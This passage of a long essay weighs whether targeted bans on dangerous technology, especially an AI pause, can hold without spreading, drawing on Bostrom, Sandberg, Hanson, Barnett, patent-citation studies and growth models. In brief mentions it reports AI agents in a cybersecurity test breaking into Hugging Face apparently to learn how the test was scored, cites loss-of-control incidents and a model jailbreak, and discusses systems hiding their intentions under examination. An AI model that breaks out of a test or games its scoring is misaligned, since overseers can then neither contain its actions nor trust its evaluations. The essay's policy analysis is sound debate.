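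Kurzweil and Kaczynski disagree about whether technology's benefits outweigh its harms, and about how finely people can separate the useful parts of a technology from the dangerous ones. The first dispute is largely about values, such as how much freedom people should give up for a longer life. The second is more a question of fact, and it determines whether a targeted ban can work. Somebody could share Kaczynski's gloom about industrial society and still think that a ban on replicating machines would work.

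### A dilemma for anyone who bans one thing

A better argument for inseparability starts from Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, which holds that humanity will obtain every important basic capability within reach unless development effectively ceases. This argument assumes only that general progress eventually brings dangerous technology within reach, so it can apply even if useful technology does not depend on dangerous technology.

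1. Under a targeted ban, research continues in every other area.
2. If the conjecture is true, people will eventually obtain the forbidden capability as well.
3. They may reach it through work in some permitted field, or the direct route may become so easy that, in Bostrom's words, "even a tiny effort will succeed".
4. As time passes, the authority therefore has to watch for smaller projects and for more ways of reaching the same capability.
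5. It can respond by enforcing the ban ever more strictly or by extending it to the permitted work that leads to the capability. If it does neither, the ban fails.
6. Strict enough enforcement would make ordinary research impractical, and enough extensions would make it illegal. The authority ends up with something close to a general halt or with no effective ban.

An example with invented numbers shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose that building a forbidden weapon takes 10,000 person-years of work today, that general progress halves this figure every five years, and that the authority reliably catches any project larger than 10 person-years. The ban is then secure for *h* × log₂(*E*/*D*) years, where *E* is the effort needed now, *D* is the smallest project the authority can detect and *h* is the halving time, which gives about fifty years. For the ban to last another fifty, the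 authority would have to detect a project that takes one person about three and a half days.

Sandberg reaches a similar conclusion without the numbers. He calls technologies "lightweight" if people can develop them in small, cheap and hard-to-monitor settings. He expects somebody to develop deadly ones sooner or later despite attempts to ban them, because he thinks any large group of people will contain a few outliers who want to.

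### How well the dilemma holds up

Using the conjecture to argue that a world authority could not permanently block a dangerous technology comes close to assuming the conclusion. The conjecture amounts to a claim that nobody will permanently block an important capability while research continues elsewhere, but a world authority might be able to do exactly that. Bostrom introduces it as a "bolder version" of the idea that *most* important capabilities will arrive if development continues on a broad front. The milder idea is consistent with an authority permanently suppressing three or four weapons while thousands of other inventions go ahead.

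No one has ever had worldwide authority over research, so history is little help in choosing between the two versions. Sandberg's survey of past bans suggests that this lack of authority matters, because he found that bans can work when there is a single point of decision and enforcement, and tend to fail when many parties are involved. In 1996, for example, Congress barred federal money for research that destroys human embryos. Private funders kept paying for stem-cell work, and American states later added money so that the researchers would not move abroad. A singleton could have closed both of these routes around the ban. However, Sandberg judges that none of the bans he studied was watertight.

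The steady fall in the effort required is also an assumption, since a project may have a minimum size that cleverness cannot reduce. Sandberg notes that governments failed to keep the general secrets of nuclear weapons but could still restrict the materials and key components. In the example above, if the weapon always needed at least 100 person-years of work, the authority would catch every attempt and the ban could last indefinitely. The dilemma is therefore most serious for lightweight technologies, and we may not know in advance which ones those are.

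Charles Babbage planned a mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and according to Sandberg, the engineering of his time was probably good enough to build it. Engineers finished most of it only in 1991, about 170 years later. By then, electronic computers had been doing the same work, and far more, for decades. The delay may therefore have mattered little, because the capability arrived by another route, much as we would expect from the conjecture.

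A capability can also be within reach without anyone using it. Sandberg takes the conjecture to be about what a civilisation *could* do if somebody wanted to. Most countries banned human reproductive cloning after the birth of Dolly the sheep, and Sandberg thinks the restriction succeeded because hardly anyone wanted to clone people. A 1995 protocol banned weapons designed to blind people before any army had used them in battle, and there seems to be little interest in them now, although some countries have developed lasers that dazzle. These cases are reassuring about weapons that only a state would build, but much less so about a weapon that one person could build, because a single person who wanted it would be enough.

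Progress that helps a secret project may also help the people looking for it. A ban remains secure if the smallest project the authority can detect shrinks as fast as the effort needed to build the technology. Sensors that responded only to a forbidden material might also make enforcement less intrusive. Other inventions could make a breach less harmful, or give people a safer way to get what they wanted from the dangerous technology, though nothing guarantees that such protection will come before the danger. Sandberg imagines a history in which vaccines came before long sea voyages and the great epidemics in the Americas never happened.

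When an authority does have to extend its ban, one extension may be enough. In 2006 the United States restricted internet gambling by preventing banks and credit card companies from processing the payments. Some people evaded the law, but it stopped a large market from growing up around American customers, and it didn't require a ban on websites or home computers. The extension worked because most of the money passed through a few companies that were easy to regulate.

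After decades of drug enforcement, illegal production is still widespread, and criminals have kept inventing new drugs and new ways to make them. Meanwhile, scientific research into how people might use the drugs fell drastically. Sandberg thinks this is because researchers usually work openly, for organisations that obey the law and depend on funding, whereas criminals are already breaking the law. Stricter enforcement can therefore stop useful work long before it stops harmful work.

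### Berglas and the ban on faster computers

The programmer Anthony Berglas applied similar reasoning to computing between about 2009 and 2012. *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, quotes his argument at length. Berglas thought that trying to stop people from building intelligent computers was like trying to stop the spread of knowledge. He argued that once the field came close to success, "a small team of clever programmers anywhere in the world" would be enough to finish the work. Anyone enforcing a ban on AI research would have to find that team.

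He therefore proposed banning the manufacture of faster computer chips, a broader target but one that would be easier to detect. Advanced chips require very pure silicon, complex designs and extremely precise machinery, so nobody can make them in a garage. People could keep the computers they had, but programmers would lack the computing power that he thought AI would need.

His precedent was nuclear fuel. A bomb is fairly easy to make once somebody has enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium, but the fuel is very hard to make, and governments control it. He also thought people would refuse a safe, affordable car that ran on plutonium, because of the danger of scattering plutonium throughout society, and that they should feel the same about faster chips.

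*Slowing Moore's Law* supports the practical part of this. Moore's Law is the long-running trend for chips to hold more and more transistors. It had continued for about sixty years when the essay appeared, but the essay argues that nobody had seriously tried to stop it. Governments had subsidised the industry, so its steady progress is weak evidence of how it would fare under a worldwide ban.

The industry was also very concentrated. Fewer than fourteen companies did most of the world's chip manufacturing. About twenty could make an older generation of chips, but only five could make the newest. One factory cost about $1.5 billion in 1998. By 2012 its successors cost more than $9 billion, and one manufacturer was planning another factory at more than $26 billion, roughly the inflation-adjusted cost of the Manhattan Project. Inspectors could easily find factories on this scale.

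The essay compares the industry to a bow tie, in which many inputs pass through a small knot and then spread out into countless uses. This makes the ban easy to enforce, but a freeze on chips would restrain hospitals, weather forecasters and makers of cheap phones as well as the secret AI team. The essay warns that a freeze would probably limit how far the price of computing could fall, that the developing world would be among those harmed, and that any delay in economic growth leads to deaths. The plutonium car example doesn't capture this loss, because nobody had come to rely on such cars, whereas almost every industry had come to rely on better chips.

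Berglas's chip ban would have stopped progress in one of the world's most useful industries and still left part of the danger in place. His essay distinguishes between copying a human brain in software, which would need enormous computing power, and designing an intelligent program from scratch, which might need much less if somebody found good enough algorithms. He later stopped believing that anyone could effectively restrict hardware or otherwise prevent the creation of a machine with general intelligence.

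Other writers have since proposed using the same choke point more selectively. Aguirre (2023), in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, proposed hard limits on the computation that anyone may use to train and run neural networks, and argued that researchers could still build enormously useful AI within those limits. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have proposed an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would restrict large-scale AI training and dangerous AI research but preserve access to current, safe applications. Under either plan, a hospital could keep buying faster computers. The drawback is that inspectors would have to know what people are doing with their chips, whereas Berglas's inspectors would only have had to look for factories.

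### Halting everything or banning nothing

People who believe that dangerous and useful technology cannot be separated can draw opposite conclusions. Kaczynski concluded that society should give up the whole technological system. Someone else could conclude that bans are useless, and that the only sensible course is to let research continue and build defences as quickly as possible.

A general halt to research would keep a forbidden weapon from becoming easier to build each year. But if a small group could already build the weapon with existing equipment, the danger would remain, and the halt would prevent anyone from inventing a defence. To remove the danger, the authority would have to destroy equipment and knowledge that people already have, as Kaczynski wanted. By his own medical example, that would mean giving up most of modern medicine. A general halt would also be harder to enforce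 than a targeted ban, because inspectors would have to look for every kind of invention instead of one.

Building defences and banning nothing avoids these drawbacks, but it fits poorly with the premise that led to it. If nobody can slow down dangerous technology without slowing down useful technology, it is hard to see how anyone could speed up the useful kind alone. Vaccine research, for example, would advance the making of pathogens just as quickly. Anybody who expects defences to get ahead must think the two are at least partly separable, in which case a targeted ban might also do some good. Sandberg seems to recognise this, as he would like more attention to speeding up protective technologies but accepts that slowing risky ones can be important too.

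Some people want to restrict a capability for now even though they accept that it will arrive eventually. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes one such proposal from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, which argues that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until 2040 so that the world is ready. This restriction would have to last only about fourteen years.

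## The case that a narrow ban will keep growing

Even fourteen years may be long enough for a narrow restriction to become a wide one. Someone could agree with Kurzweil that researchers can give up a dangerous capability and keep the rest of a field, and still expect the ban to spread. It could spread because costs fall, because the definition is vague, or because the people running the ban have reasons to extend it. The economist Robin Hanson made all these arguments in 2026 against proposals to pause the development of powerful AI.

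### Falling costs

Most supporters of a pause want governments to regulate only the few companies that can afford to build the most powerful AI systems. Some say a treaty between the United States and China would be enough. Hanson doubts that the group will stay small. He estimates that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year over the last four years, give or take a factor of three. So each year more countries and companies can afford any given level of AI. An authority trying to control that level would have to monitor all of them, and eventually ordinary computers as well as specialised chips. Hanson sees no obvious limit to how far this monitoring would expand.

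Suppose a banned capability costs $1 billion, which perhaps a few dozen organisations could afford. If the cost falls tenfold a year, it will be $1 million after three years, and many thousands of companies could afford it. The authority enforcing the ban would then have far more organisations to watch, even though the wording of the ban was the same.

Other measurements roughly agree with Hanson's. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming had fallen by a factor of about five to ten each year. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) gives a slower fall of 71 per cent a year, after adjusting for speed and other features.

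These prices are for using a finished system, but most proposed bans apply to training one. A company can make a system cheaper to run by spending more on training it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that a tenfold saving in running a system takes ten to a hundred times more computation in training. A limit on *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, would rule out some of these savings.

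*Algorithmic efficiency*, or how little training compute is needed to reach a given level of capability, matters more for a training ban. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that it improves about threefold a year, with another 1.3-fold from cheaper hardware. The paper concludes that inspectors will have to monitor more and more computing, or monitor a great deal from the start. The second option would avoid repeated extensions, but the ban would hardly be narrow.

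Some supporters of a ban accept most of this. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) builds on the agreement that his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed. He expects that governments will have to lower the limit on training and monitor smaller groups of chips as algorithms improve. He thinks they would probably also have to restrict some research to restrain AI for more than a few months. Ideally, they would restrict only research that raises general AI capabilities. Inspectors might regularly interview researchers about their work. A ban on building one kind of system would then also limit what people may study. Supporters would choose this expansion deliberately, to make later extensions less necessary.

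AI itself could make a ban harder to enforce. *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* argues that once a model can do AI research, somebody in a garage might do work that used to take a team of PhDs, and secret projects would be harder to catch.

### Whether a ban would slow the fall

Hanson extends a trend from years when AI companies were free to build what they liked, and a ban would change those conditions. According to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, the price of a given capability falls because companies keep releasing new models that offer more for the money, while the posted prices of existing models do not fall. A ban that stopped these releases might stop much of the decline, though companies could still release cheaper models below the limit.

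Algorithmic progress may also depend on scale. Some innovations save more computation the larger the model is, so people get the full benefit only if they keep building larger models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates, partly by extrapolation, that two such innovations could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The compute used for notable models was growing about fourfold a year, and a ban would have cut that growth short.

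A ban would do less to stop people from having the ideas. Peter Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much computing the inventors had used. About half would still have been possible if nobody could use more computation than it took to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model, or if nobody could use more than eight H100s, which are powerful AI chips. The researchers who invented the transformer trained their models on one machine with eight older chips.

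Half of the innovations may not account for half of the progress, because the count gives a minor improvement the same weight as the transformer. The count also leaves out failed experiments, which can use a lot of computing. But researchers under a cap would presumably waste less and look for methods that suit small machines. A cap would probably slow the fall in cost without stopping it, which would give the authority more time before each extension.

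 A cap would probably slow the fall in cost without stopping it, which would give the authority more time before each extension.

The authority could also give up on older capabilities and regulate only the most powerful systems of the day. Hanson thinks this might make sense if stronger systems could keep weaker ones in check. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the price of running the most advanced systems was rising between threefold and eighteenfold a year. But the high price only helps the authority while those systems keep improving. If a ban stops them improving, more and more people will catch up and come under the rules.

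### Where AI ends and other software begins

A regulator could define AI by the structures that today's most advanced systems share, but Hanson objects that many other structures are possible, some of them promising. If the regulator instead defined AI by what it does, as software that gives people powerful help, the definition could plausibly cover most software. He sees a real risk that an AI agency would end up regulating most of the world's software and hardware.

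A limit on training compute avoids the problem of definition, at least at first, because inspectors can count operations without deciding whether a program is intelligent. Nobody writing a spreadsheet would come near the limit. But compute is only an indirect measure of danger. When a better algorithm can produce the same capability with less compute than the limit, the authority has to lower the limit, and the problem of falling costs returns.

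It can be just as hard to separate the dangerous and useful abilities of a single model. In June 2026 the US government was holding up deployment of Anthropic's model Fable until the company fixed a "jailbreak", a way for users to get around its safeguards. *AI #173* argues that no such fix was possible, because a model good at writing secure code also has the skills to attack insecure code. Anthropic could make the safeguards less strict or remove much of Fable's programming ability.

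The dispute did not lead to a lasting ban on capable programming models. In November, Anthropic announced that a later version, Fable 5.2, was generally available with strong cybersecurity safeguards. A government can tolerate an unclear boundary between what is banned and what is allowed when it expects to survive the mistakes, but it would have less reason to do so with a capability that could destroy civilisation.

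### The regulatory ratchet

Hanson also says that many agencies have slowly widened their scope even when public opinion and technology stayed much the same. This is one form of the *regulatory ratchet*, the tendency of rules to tighten after alarms and not to loosen afterwards. The law professor Mark Lee (2019), in *The Regulatory Ratchet*, explains how one rule can lead to another:

1. Regulators adopt a rule to solve a problem. They gain little if it works and lose little if it fails, so its results have little influence on what they do next.
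2. The costs fall on a large, scattered group. Each person loses a small amount, often years later, and few of them connect the loss with the rule.
3. Other people come to benefit from the rule, or to earn a living from helping those who do. They and the regulators oppose repeal.
4. The costs show up as a new problem. Few people know what caused it, so politicians find it easier to add a rule than to remove one.

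Executive pay is one of Lee's examples. State and federal laws made hostile takeovers more expensive, which he argues protected overpaid managers. When their salaries caused an outcry, Congress left the takeover laws alone and ended the tax deduction for top salaries above $1 million. That made stock options more attractive, and Congress and federal agencies then regulated stock options.

Lee's account rests on hidden costs, but blame probably matters too. An official who approves a technology that kills people can expect a public inquiry, but if the official forbids one that would have saved as many, the victims will never know the ban was responsible. It is therefore safer for the official to extend the ban after every alarm and leave it unchanged in years without one.

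Both pressures should be unusually strong for a ban on development, because few people notice the loss of a medicine that was never invented. AI might be an exception at first, since a ban would cost a few very rich companies a great deal of money and they would know who was responsible. After a generation, though, those companies might have closed or moved into other business, and the only remaining losers would be the scattered ones Lee describes.

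The evidence that rules keep growing this way is weak. *Never Letting a Crisis Go to Waste and the Ratcheting Effect* reports that COVID-related restrictions in US states grew by 0.41 per cent between 2019 and 2020 and by 0.72 per cent between 2020 and 2021. The pandemic continued through 2021, so these figures don't show whether the rules outlasted it. *The Rise of the Regulators* (Vitali and Marsh, 2024) attributes Britain's growing burden of rules to a "risk aversion ratchet", but when it was written the prime minister and the chancellor had both promised to cut red tape.

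Rules can also loosen, as the recombinant DNA guidelines did. Congress deregulated airline fares and routes in 1978, and the board that had controlled them later closed. Lee points out that Congress also repealed the requirement to buy health insurance, effective in 2019. He suspects that the ratchet failed there because people saw their premiums rise every year, but he admits that his model does not explain why it ever fails. His examples are nearly all rules that grew, so they provide little evidence of how often rules grow.

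AI policy has already swung away from regulation once. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *When Did Common Sense AI Policy Become Radical?* (2026) describes a Canadian government task force on AI strategy in which only four of the thirty members focused on safety. A few years earlier, Elon Musk had called for a pause and the Biden administration was developing an "AI Bill of Rights". This shows that alarm can fade, but it is a poor test of whether a narrow ban will keep growing, because there was no established AI ban with its own staff and budget to defend.

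### Regulators who copy one another

Hanson doubts that the risk of losing business to other countries does much to stop a country from overregulating a technology. In *The World Forager Elite*, written during the COVID-19 pandemic, he argues that rules in one country can kill a technology, even when dozens of other countries could profit by allowing it, because regulators everywhere belong to one culture. In his account, prominent people around the world talk until they reach a consensus, then press the authorities to follow it. A regulator who departs from the consensus will get far more blame if something goes wrong.

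Hanson compares the spread of regulation to a band of foragers settling a dispute by gossiping until they agree. Nobody needs to give an order, because anyone who resists loses status. If he is right, overregulation can reach the whole world without a world government.

Hanson offers several examples. Most countries copied the American decision to nationalise the radio spectrum, which he considers a mistake. Some people expected China to allow human cloning, but it did not. Early in the pandemic, health authorities planned to treat the new virus like earlier ones, then nearly all of them quickly switched to lockdowns and masks. He finds the sudden change telling because no strong new evidence had appeared.

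The pandemic also produced exceptions. Sweden never imposed a general lockdown, and in 2021 British researchers deliberately infected volunteers with the virus, a kind of trial that Hanson had described as rejected everywhere. Countries may also copy each other for less worrying reasons. Hanson relays the economist John Nye's suggestion that only a few countries can pursue a new technology at first, so they write the first rules, which cautious regulators elsewhere later adopt. AI would fit that pattern, since few countries lead the field.

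Conformity explains how a rule could spread across countries, but not why it would become stricter. Hanson observes that policy has varied much more over time than from place to place, and a change in consensus can loosen rules everywhere at once. But if every country bans a technology, nobody can point to one that allowed it and came to no harm. A world authority would also lack such an example unless it let some regions experiment.

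### From a temporary pause to an indefinite ban

A ban can also outlast its purpose. Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) describes three ways this could happen. Governments might write an indefinite ban into law, as many have done with human cloning. They might extend a temporary one, as Germany did when its three-month moratorium on nuclear energy in 2011 became part of a complete phase-out. Or they might leave AI legal but regulate it so strictly that nobody could build it, which he compared to nuclear power in the United States.

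He put the chance of an indefinite pause at 10 to 50 per cent. He defined this as legal restrictions with no fixed end date that would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years, compared with a world without them. "Advanced AI" meant systems that could cheaply do nearly all human intellectual work. The estimate therefore covers a long ban on one very broad capability, not a halt to all technology, and it includes bans that people eventually lift.

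Barnett expected a temporary pause to continue by default because nobody knows how to prove that an AI system is safe. Many people worry that a system might hide its intentions even under close examination. If so, good behaviour in a test proves little, since a deceptive system would behave well too. Barnett doubted that companies could meet a strict standard of proof within decades, or perhaps centuries.

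A long pause could also become more dangerous to end. If chips kept improving while training stopped, unused computing power would build up, and companies could use it to build much more powerful systems as soon as the authority lifted the ban. This buildup is called a *compute overhang*. It would grow every year, giving the authority more reason to wait.

Readers of the essay questioned whether the authority would need proof. One thought that even a 20 per cent chance of becoming 80 per cent sure of safety would justify decades of waiting. Another wanted to approve particular kinds of AI as experts found them safe and restrict the rest indefinitely. That would spare much useful technology, but it would reverse the usual rule of a targeted ban, because developers would need permission for each new system.

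Research during the pause might not supply the missing evidence either. Hanson argues that people mostly learn to control things by working with examples of them, which a ban on powerful AI would prevent. Bostrom describes how delay could continue even without new fears, because each time the launch date arrives, the people in charge may prefer to wait a little longer, especially if they are neither old nor ill. He expects competition to end such delays in most cases, but a single authority would have no competitors.

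### Whether enforcement would require a police state

Barnett thought that keeping AI banned for more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state. A country that broke the ban could become enormously rich, and governments have not even eliminated tax havens, where the rewards are smaller. He concluded that a lasting ban would probably need a world government. The thought experiment of a single authority assumes such a government, but leaves open how closely it would have to watch people.

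His answer again depends on falling costs. From an estimate of the human brain's computation, he argued that about 10^24 operations should eventually be enough to train human-level AI. That much computation cost around $1 million in 2023, and the price of computation had halved every two or three years since 1945. Even if a ban made hardware 1,000 per cent more expensive, he thought a decade of progress might cancel the increase. Better algorithms would reduce the cost further, and small groups of researchers could find and share them. Stopping that would mean policing what people normally regard as free speech.

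Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who took part in the same debate, argued that a world government able to enforce a pause would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny, itself an existential catastrophe.

Part of this argument assumes that chips would keep improving during the ban, but an authority could largely prevent that by controlling the chip factories. Algorithms are harder to control. Matthew Barnett believes that researchers can develop many of them with modest resources, and Peter Barnett's count of innovations supports this.

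A reader also objected that people would rather give up the pause than accept totalitarian rule. Barnett replied that about 26 per cent of the world's population already lived in closed autocracies. But even if he is right about the surveillance, a ban could collapse before anyone built the police state, much as Heninger expects coercive institutions to fail when people stop believing in them. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* raises the opposite worry to Barnett's, that a pause is unlikely to last. Barnett himself did not consider a permanent ban particularly plausible.

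### What has changed since 2023

Barnett opposed an indefinite pause partly because he thought the case for an AI catastrophe was abstract and had little to do with how real systems behaved. GPT-4, then the leading model, seemed to understand ordinary morality and generally did what people asked. He expected companies to train later systems to be kind and patient, and saw no strong reason to think those traits would fail in new situations.

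By late 2026 there was much more evidence about real systems, and some of it was worrying. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR reported in August that they seemed to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored. An article from the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, describes a letter in which Senator Bernie Sanders cited loss-of-control incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as grounds for a pause. The institute thought the incidents hardly justified one.

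People inside the industry had become more cautious too. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who believed no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the labs had shared safety standards, so his proposal at least included a condition for speeding up again.

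*Press Play To Continue* describes a bill from Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez for a moratorium on building data centres. Barnett had warned that people with other aims, such as protecting jobs, might take over a pause and prolong it. Their moratorium could attract many such supporters, and it would restrict harmless uses of AI along with dangerous ones.

The events of 2026 weaken Barnett's case against a pause but support his prediction that a pause would be hard to end. An authority that had seen AI agents break out of a test would have better grounds for a ban than it had in 2023, and would probably demand stronger evidence of safety before lifting the ban.

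## How tightly technologies depend on one another

*Collateral loss* is useful technology that people delay or forgo because of a ban aimed at something else. Any ban would cause an enormous collateral loss if every technology depended on every other, as Kaczynski claimed, but an authority could ban a dozen weapons with little collateral loss if most technologies were independent.

Bostrom compares inventions to balls in an urn, with elastic bands tying some of the balls together, so technologies can be partly dependent on one another. He also imagines the urn as long and tubular, because some technologies have to come before others. For example, we are unlikely to find a society that uses both jet planes and flint axes.

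Technologies can be pictured as balls in an urn, some of them joined by elastic. A ban on one technology holds its ball down and may keep others in the urn with it. Because elastic stretches, researchers may still get a connected ball out if they pull harder. But the image leaves out alternative routes to the connected technologies, and much of the harm from a ban depends on whether those routes exist.

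### Counting what a ban would block

A *dependency graph* is a diagram with a point for every technology and an arrow from each one to the technologies that need it. A route to a target is any set of technologies that together are enough to build it.

In an invented example, people can build a weapon, T, by combining either A with B or C with D. All four ingredients are useful in themselves. One other useful technology needs A, three need B, two need C and four need D. Each of these technologies needs only one of the four ingredients and has no substitute for it.

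The authority could ban T alone. No other technology would be lost, but anyone who had A and B would be one step away from the weapon. To keep people further away, the authority has to block at least one ingredient on each route. Blocking A and C eliminates the fewest technologies, namely those two and the three that need them. If researchers then discover a third route through E, which six other technologies need, the authority has to block E as well.

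| What the authority bans | Useful technologies lost | What a violator still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| T | 0 | Combine ingredients that are legal |
| T, A and C | 5 | Recreate A or C in secret, then build T |
| T, A, C and E, after the third route appears | 12 | Recreate A, C or E in secret, then build T |

In general, the authority needs a set of technologies *S* that contains at least one member of every route. The loss is the number of technologies in *S* and *D*(*S*) together, where *D*(*S*) is everything that cannot exist without some member of *S*. The authority wants the set with the smallest loss. A shared ingredient can reduce the loss greatly. Suppose all three routes also needed F, and only two other technologies did. Banning F would then block every route and eliminate three technologies instead of twelve.

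A ban can also block more technologies at each step away from its target, because the technologies that depend on the target have dependants of their own. If two more technologies depend on each blocked one, and this continues for three generations, a single ban blocks 15 technologies, including the target (1 + 2 + 4 + 8).

These totals are too high if people can find substitutes. A substitute helps only if it does the useful job without the dangerous one, because one that did everything C does would also complete the second route to T, and the authority would have to ban it too. For example, governments phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) under the Montreal Protocol because these chemicals destroy the ozone layer, and manufacturers kept making refrigerators with other coolants. Refrigeration also continued after 2016, when governments extended the protocol to some of the main replacements,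 which hardly harm the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate.

### What patents show about dependence

Nobody has drawn the whole graph, but patents give a rough picture of it. Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr (2016), in *Innovation Network*, analysed 1.8 million American patents with application dates from 1975 to 2004. Patents cite the earlier patents that they build on, so the citations show which fields draw on which. The economists then tested whether a burst of invention in one field predicts later invention in the fields that draw on it:

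1. They measured how often patents in each field cited patents in every other field before 1995, and how many years later the citations came.
2. For each year from 1995 to 2004, they counted the patents that the upstream fields had produced over the previous ten years.
3. They combined the two into an expected number of patents for each field. In symbols, the expected number for field *j* in year *t* is the sum of *c*(*j*, *k*, *a*) × *P*(*k*, *t* − *a*) over all other fields *k* and all delays *a* from one to ten years. *P* is the number of patents, and *c* is the rate at which field *j* cites patents from field *k* that are *a* years old.
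4. They compared the expected numbers with the actual ones.

Across 36 broad fields, 10 per cent more expected patenting went with about 8 per cent more actual patenting, and upstream activity accounted for 55 per cent of the variation between fields. The 55 per cent figure overstates the support for the theory, since large fields tend to stay large for many reasons. When Acemoglu and colleagues compared each field only with its own long-run average and removed the ups and downs common to all fields, upstream activity explained 14 per cent of the variation, though the effect remained about as large. Among 353 narrower classes, 10 per cent more expected patenting went with only 3 to 4 per cent more actual patenting.

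Chemical coatings and nuclear and X-ray technology illustrate this dependence. Patents in the two fields were about equally common between 1975 and 1984. Nuclear and X-ray technology took about a quarter of its outside input from electrical measuring and testing, and coatings took a similar share from a group of miscellaneous chemicals. Over the next decade, measuring and testing grew much more slowly than the miscellaneous chemicals. After 1995, patenting in coatings grew twice as fast as in nuclear and X-ray technology.

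We can use these estimates to make a rough guess at how a ban would affect a neighbouring field. Suppose an authority had closed the whole field of electrical measuring and testing, and nothing had replaced it. Expected patenting in nuclear and X-ray technology would have fallen by a quarter. Actual patenting would have fallen by about 22 per cent on the estimate for broad fields, or by about 10 per cent if it falls 3.5 per cent for every 10 per cent fall in expected patenting. This extrapolates far beyond the data, which come from ordinary variation in patenting rather than from government closures. A loss of 10 to 22 per cent in a neighbouring field would be serious but far short of a halt, and a ban on one capability would be much narrower than the ban imagined here.

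The same data are evidence that technologies do not all depend on one another. A class of technology responds to activity in about ten upstream classes, and the connection weakens beyond those. The top twenty upstream classes supply 80 per cent of the citations. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that fields neither share one pool of knowledge nor build only on their own work.

A citation is weak evidence that one invention needed another. Inventors cite influences they could have managed without, and they may depend on tools so ordinary that nobody cites them. The study also covers normal, incremental invention and does not settle whether large leaps follow the same pattern.

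Estimates of how many medicines needed earlier research depend heavily on what counts as need. Clancy's *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?* describes a study that he published in *Science* in 2025 with Pierre Azoulay, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat. They identified the 40 per cent of National Institutes of Health (NIH) grants made between 1980 and 2007 that had the worst scores from reviewers, which a smaller agency would not have funded. Of 557 drugs approved between 2000 and 2023, 14 had a patent that acknowledged money from one of these grants, but 286 had a patent that cited research the grants had paid for, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Alternative history’ shows half of drugs affected by smaller NIH*.

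The share of drugs at risk was either 2.5 per cent or 51 per cent, depending on which links to research are counted. The low figure leaves out basic findings that reached a drug company through a journal. The high one includes papers that the company could have done without, or that somebody else would have written a year later. Opponents of a ban can therefore accurately quote the higher figure, and supporters the lower one.

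### Fields that many others use

Economists call a technology *general-purpose* if many industries adopt it and build on it, as they have with electricity and computing. More technologies depend on general-purpose technologies than on any others, so banning one should cause the largest collateral loss.

In the network that Acemoglu and colleagues mapped, fields such as electrical devices and materials processing are near the centre, while many well-known fields, including drugs, are at the edge. By this measure, banning one kind of electrical component might do a great deal of damage to other fields, whereas a ban on one kind of drug would do little outside medicine.

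*Technology networks* comes closest to measuring the value of a central position. It identifies an *autocatalytic* set of fields, in which each field receives help from at least one other member, so that progress can sustain itself. At the start of the period studied, fields outside the set produced about half as many patents on average as those inside it. By 2011 they produced about a tenth as many, even though their output had not declined, because the fields inside the set had kept growing.

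The comparison measures patents, not usefulness, and companies in some industries patent far more readily than others. It therefore doesn't show that losing a central field would do ten times as much harm as losing one at the edge. The results in *Innovation Network* also hold only if the data include at least some computing and communication fields. These fields may carry much of the progress to other fields, or their boom in the 1990s may have made the pattern easy to see. In either case, an authority should expect a ban on a tool that every laboratory uses, as AI is becoming, to have very different effects from a ban on a product.

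### What happens when some combinations are forbidden

New inventions keep adding points and arrows to the dependency graph. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, modelled this process by treating new ideas as combinations of old ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* works through a numerical version. A society starts with 100 ideas, which make 4,950 possible pairs. If 1 per cent of the pairs work, it gains 49 ideas. The 149 ideas then offer 6,076 new pairs, which yield another 61. Growth looks modest for several rounds and then accelerates sharply.

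Banning one pair of ideas in the first round removes one of 4,950 possible combinations. Banning a single idea removes all 99 pairs that contain it, or 2 per cent of the total. The authority therefore loses far fewer possibilities by banning a combination than by banning an idea. Banning an idea early also rules out the later ideas that would have descended from it.

The loss matters less once there are many possibilities. By the sixth round there are 153 million new pairs to test. If each test costs $1 million, the entire output of the American economy in 2020 could have paid for only 21 million tests. An authority could forbid four-fifths of the pairs and still leave more than anybody could afford to try. Weitzman concluded that the ultimate limit on growth is people's ability to turn potential ideas into usable ones. When that is the limit, researchers who lose one project take up another.

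This reassuring result assumes that all combinations are equally good. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) allows combinations to differ in quality, with very good ones extremely rare. Suppose quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One combination in a million scores above 4.75, and one in half a million above 4.61. So if an authority banned half of a million combinations at random, the best one left would typically score only about 3 per cent lower. A real ban would not be random, and the loss could be much greater if it removed an ingredient that most of the best combinations needed.

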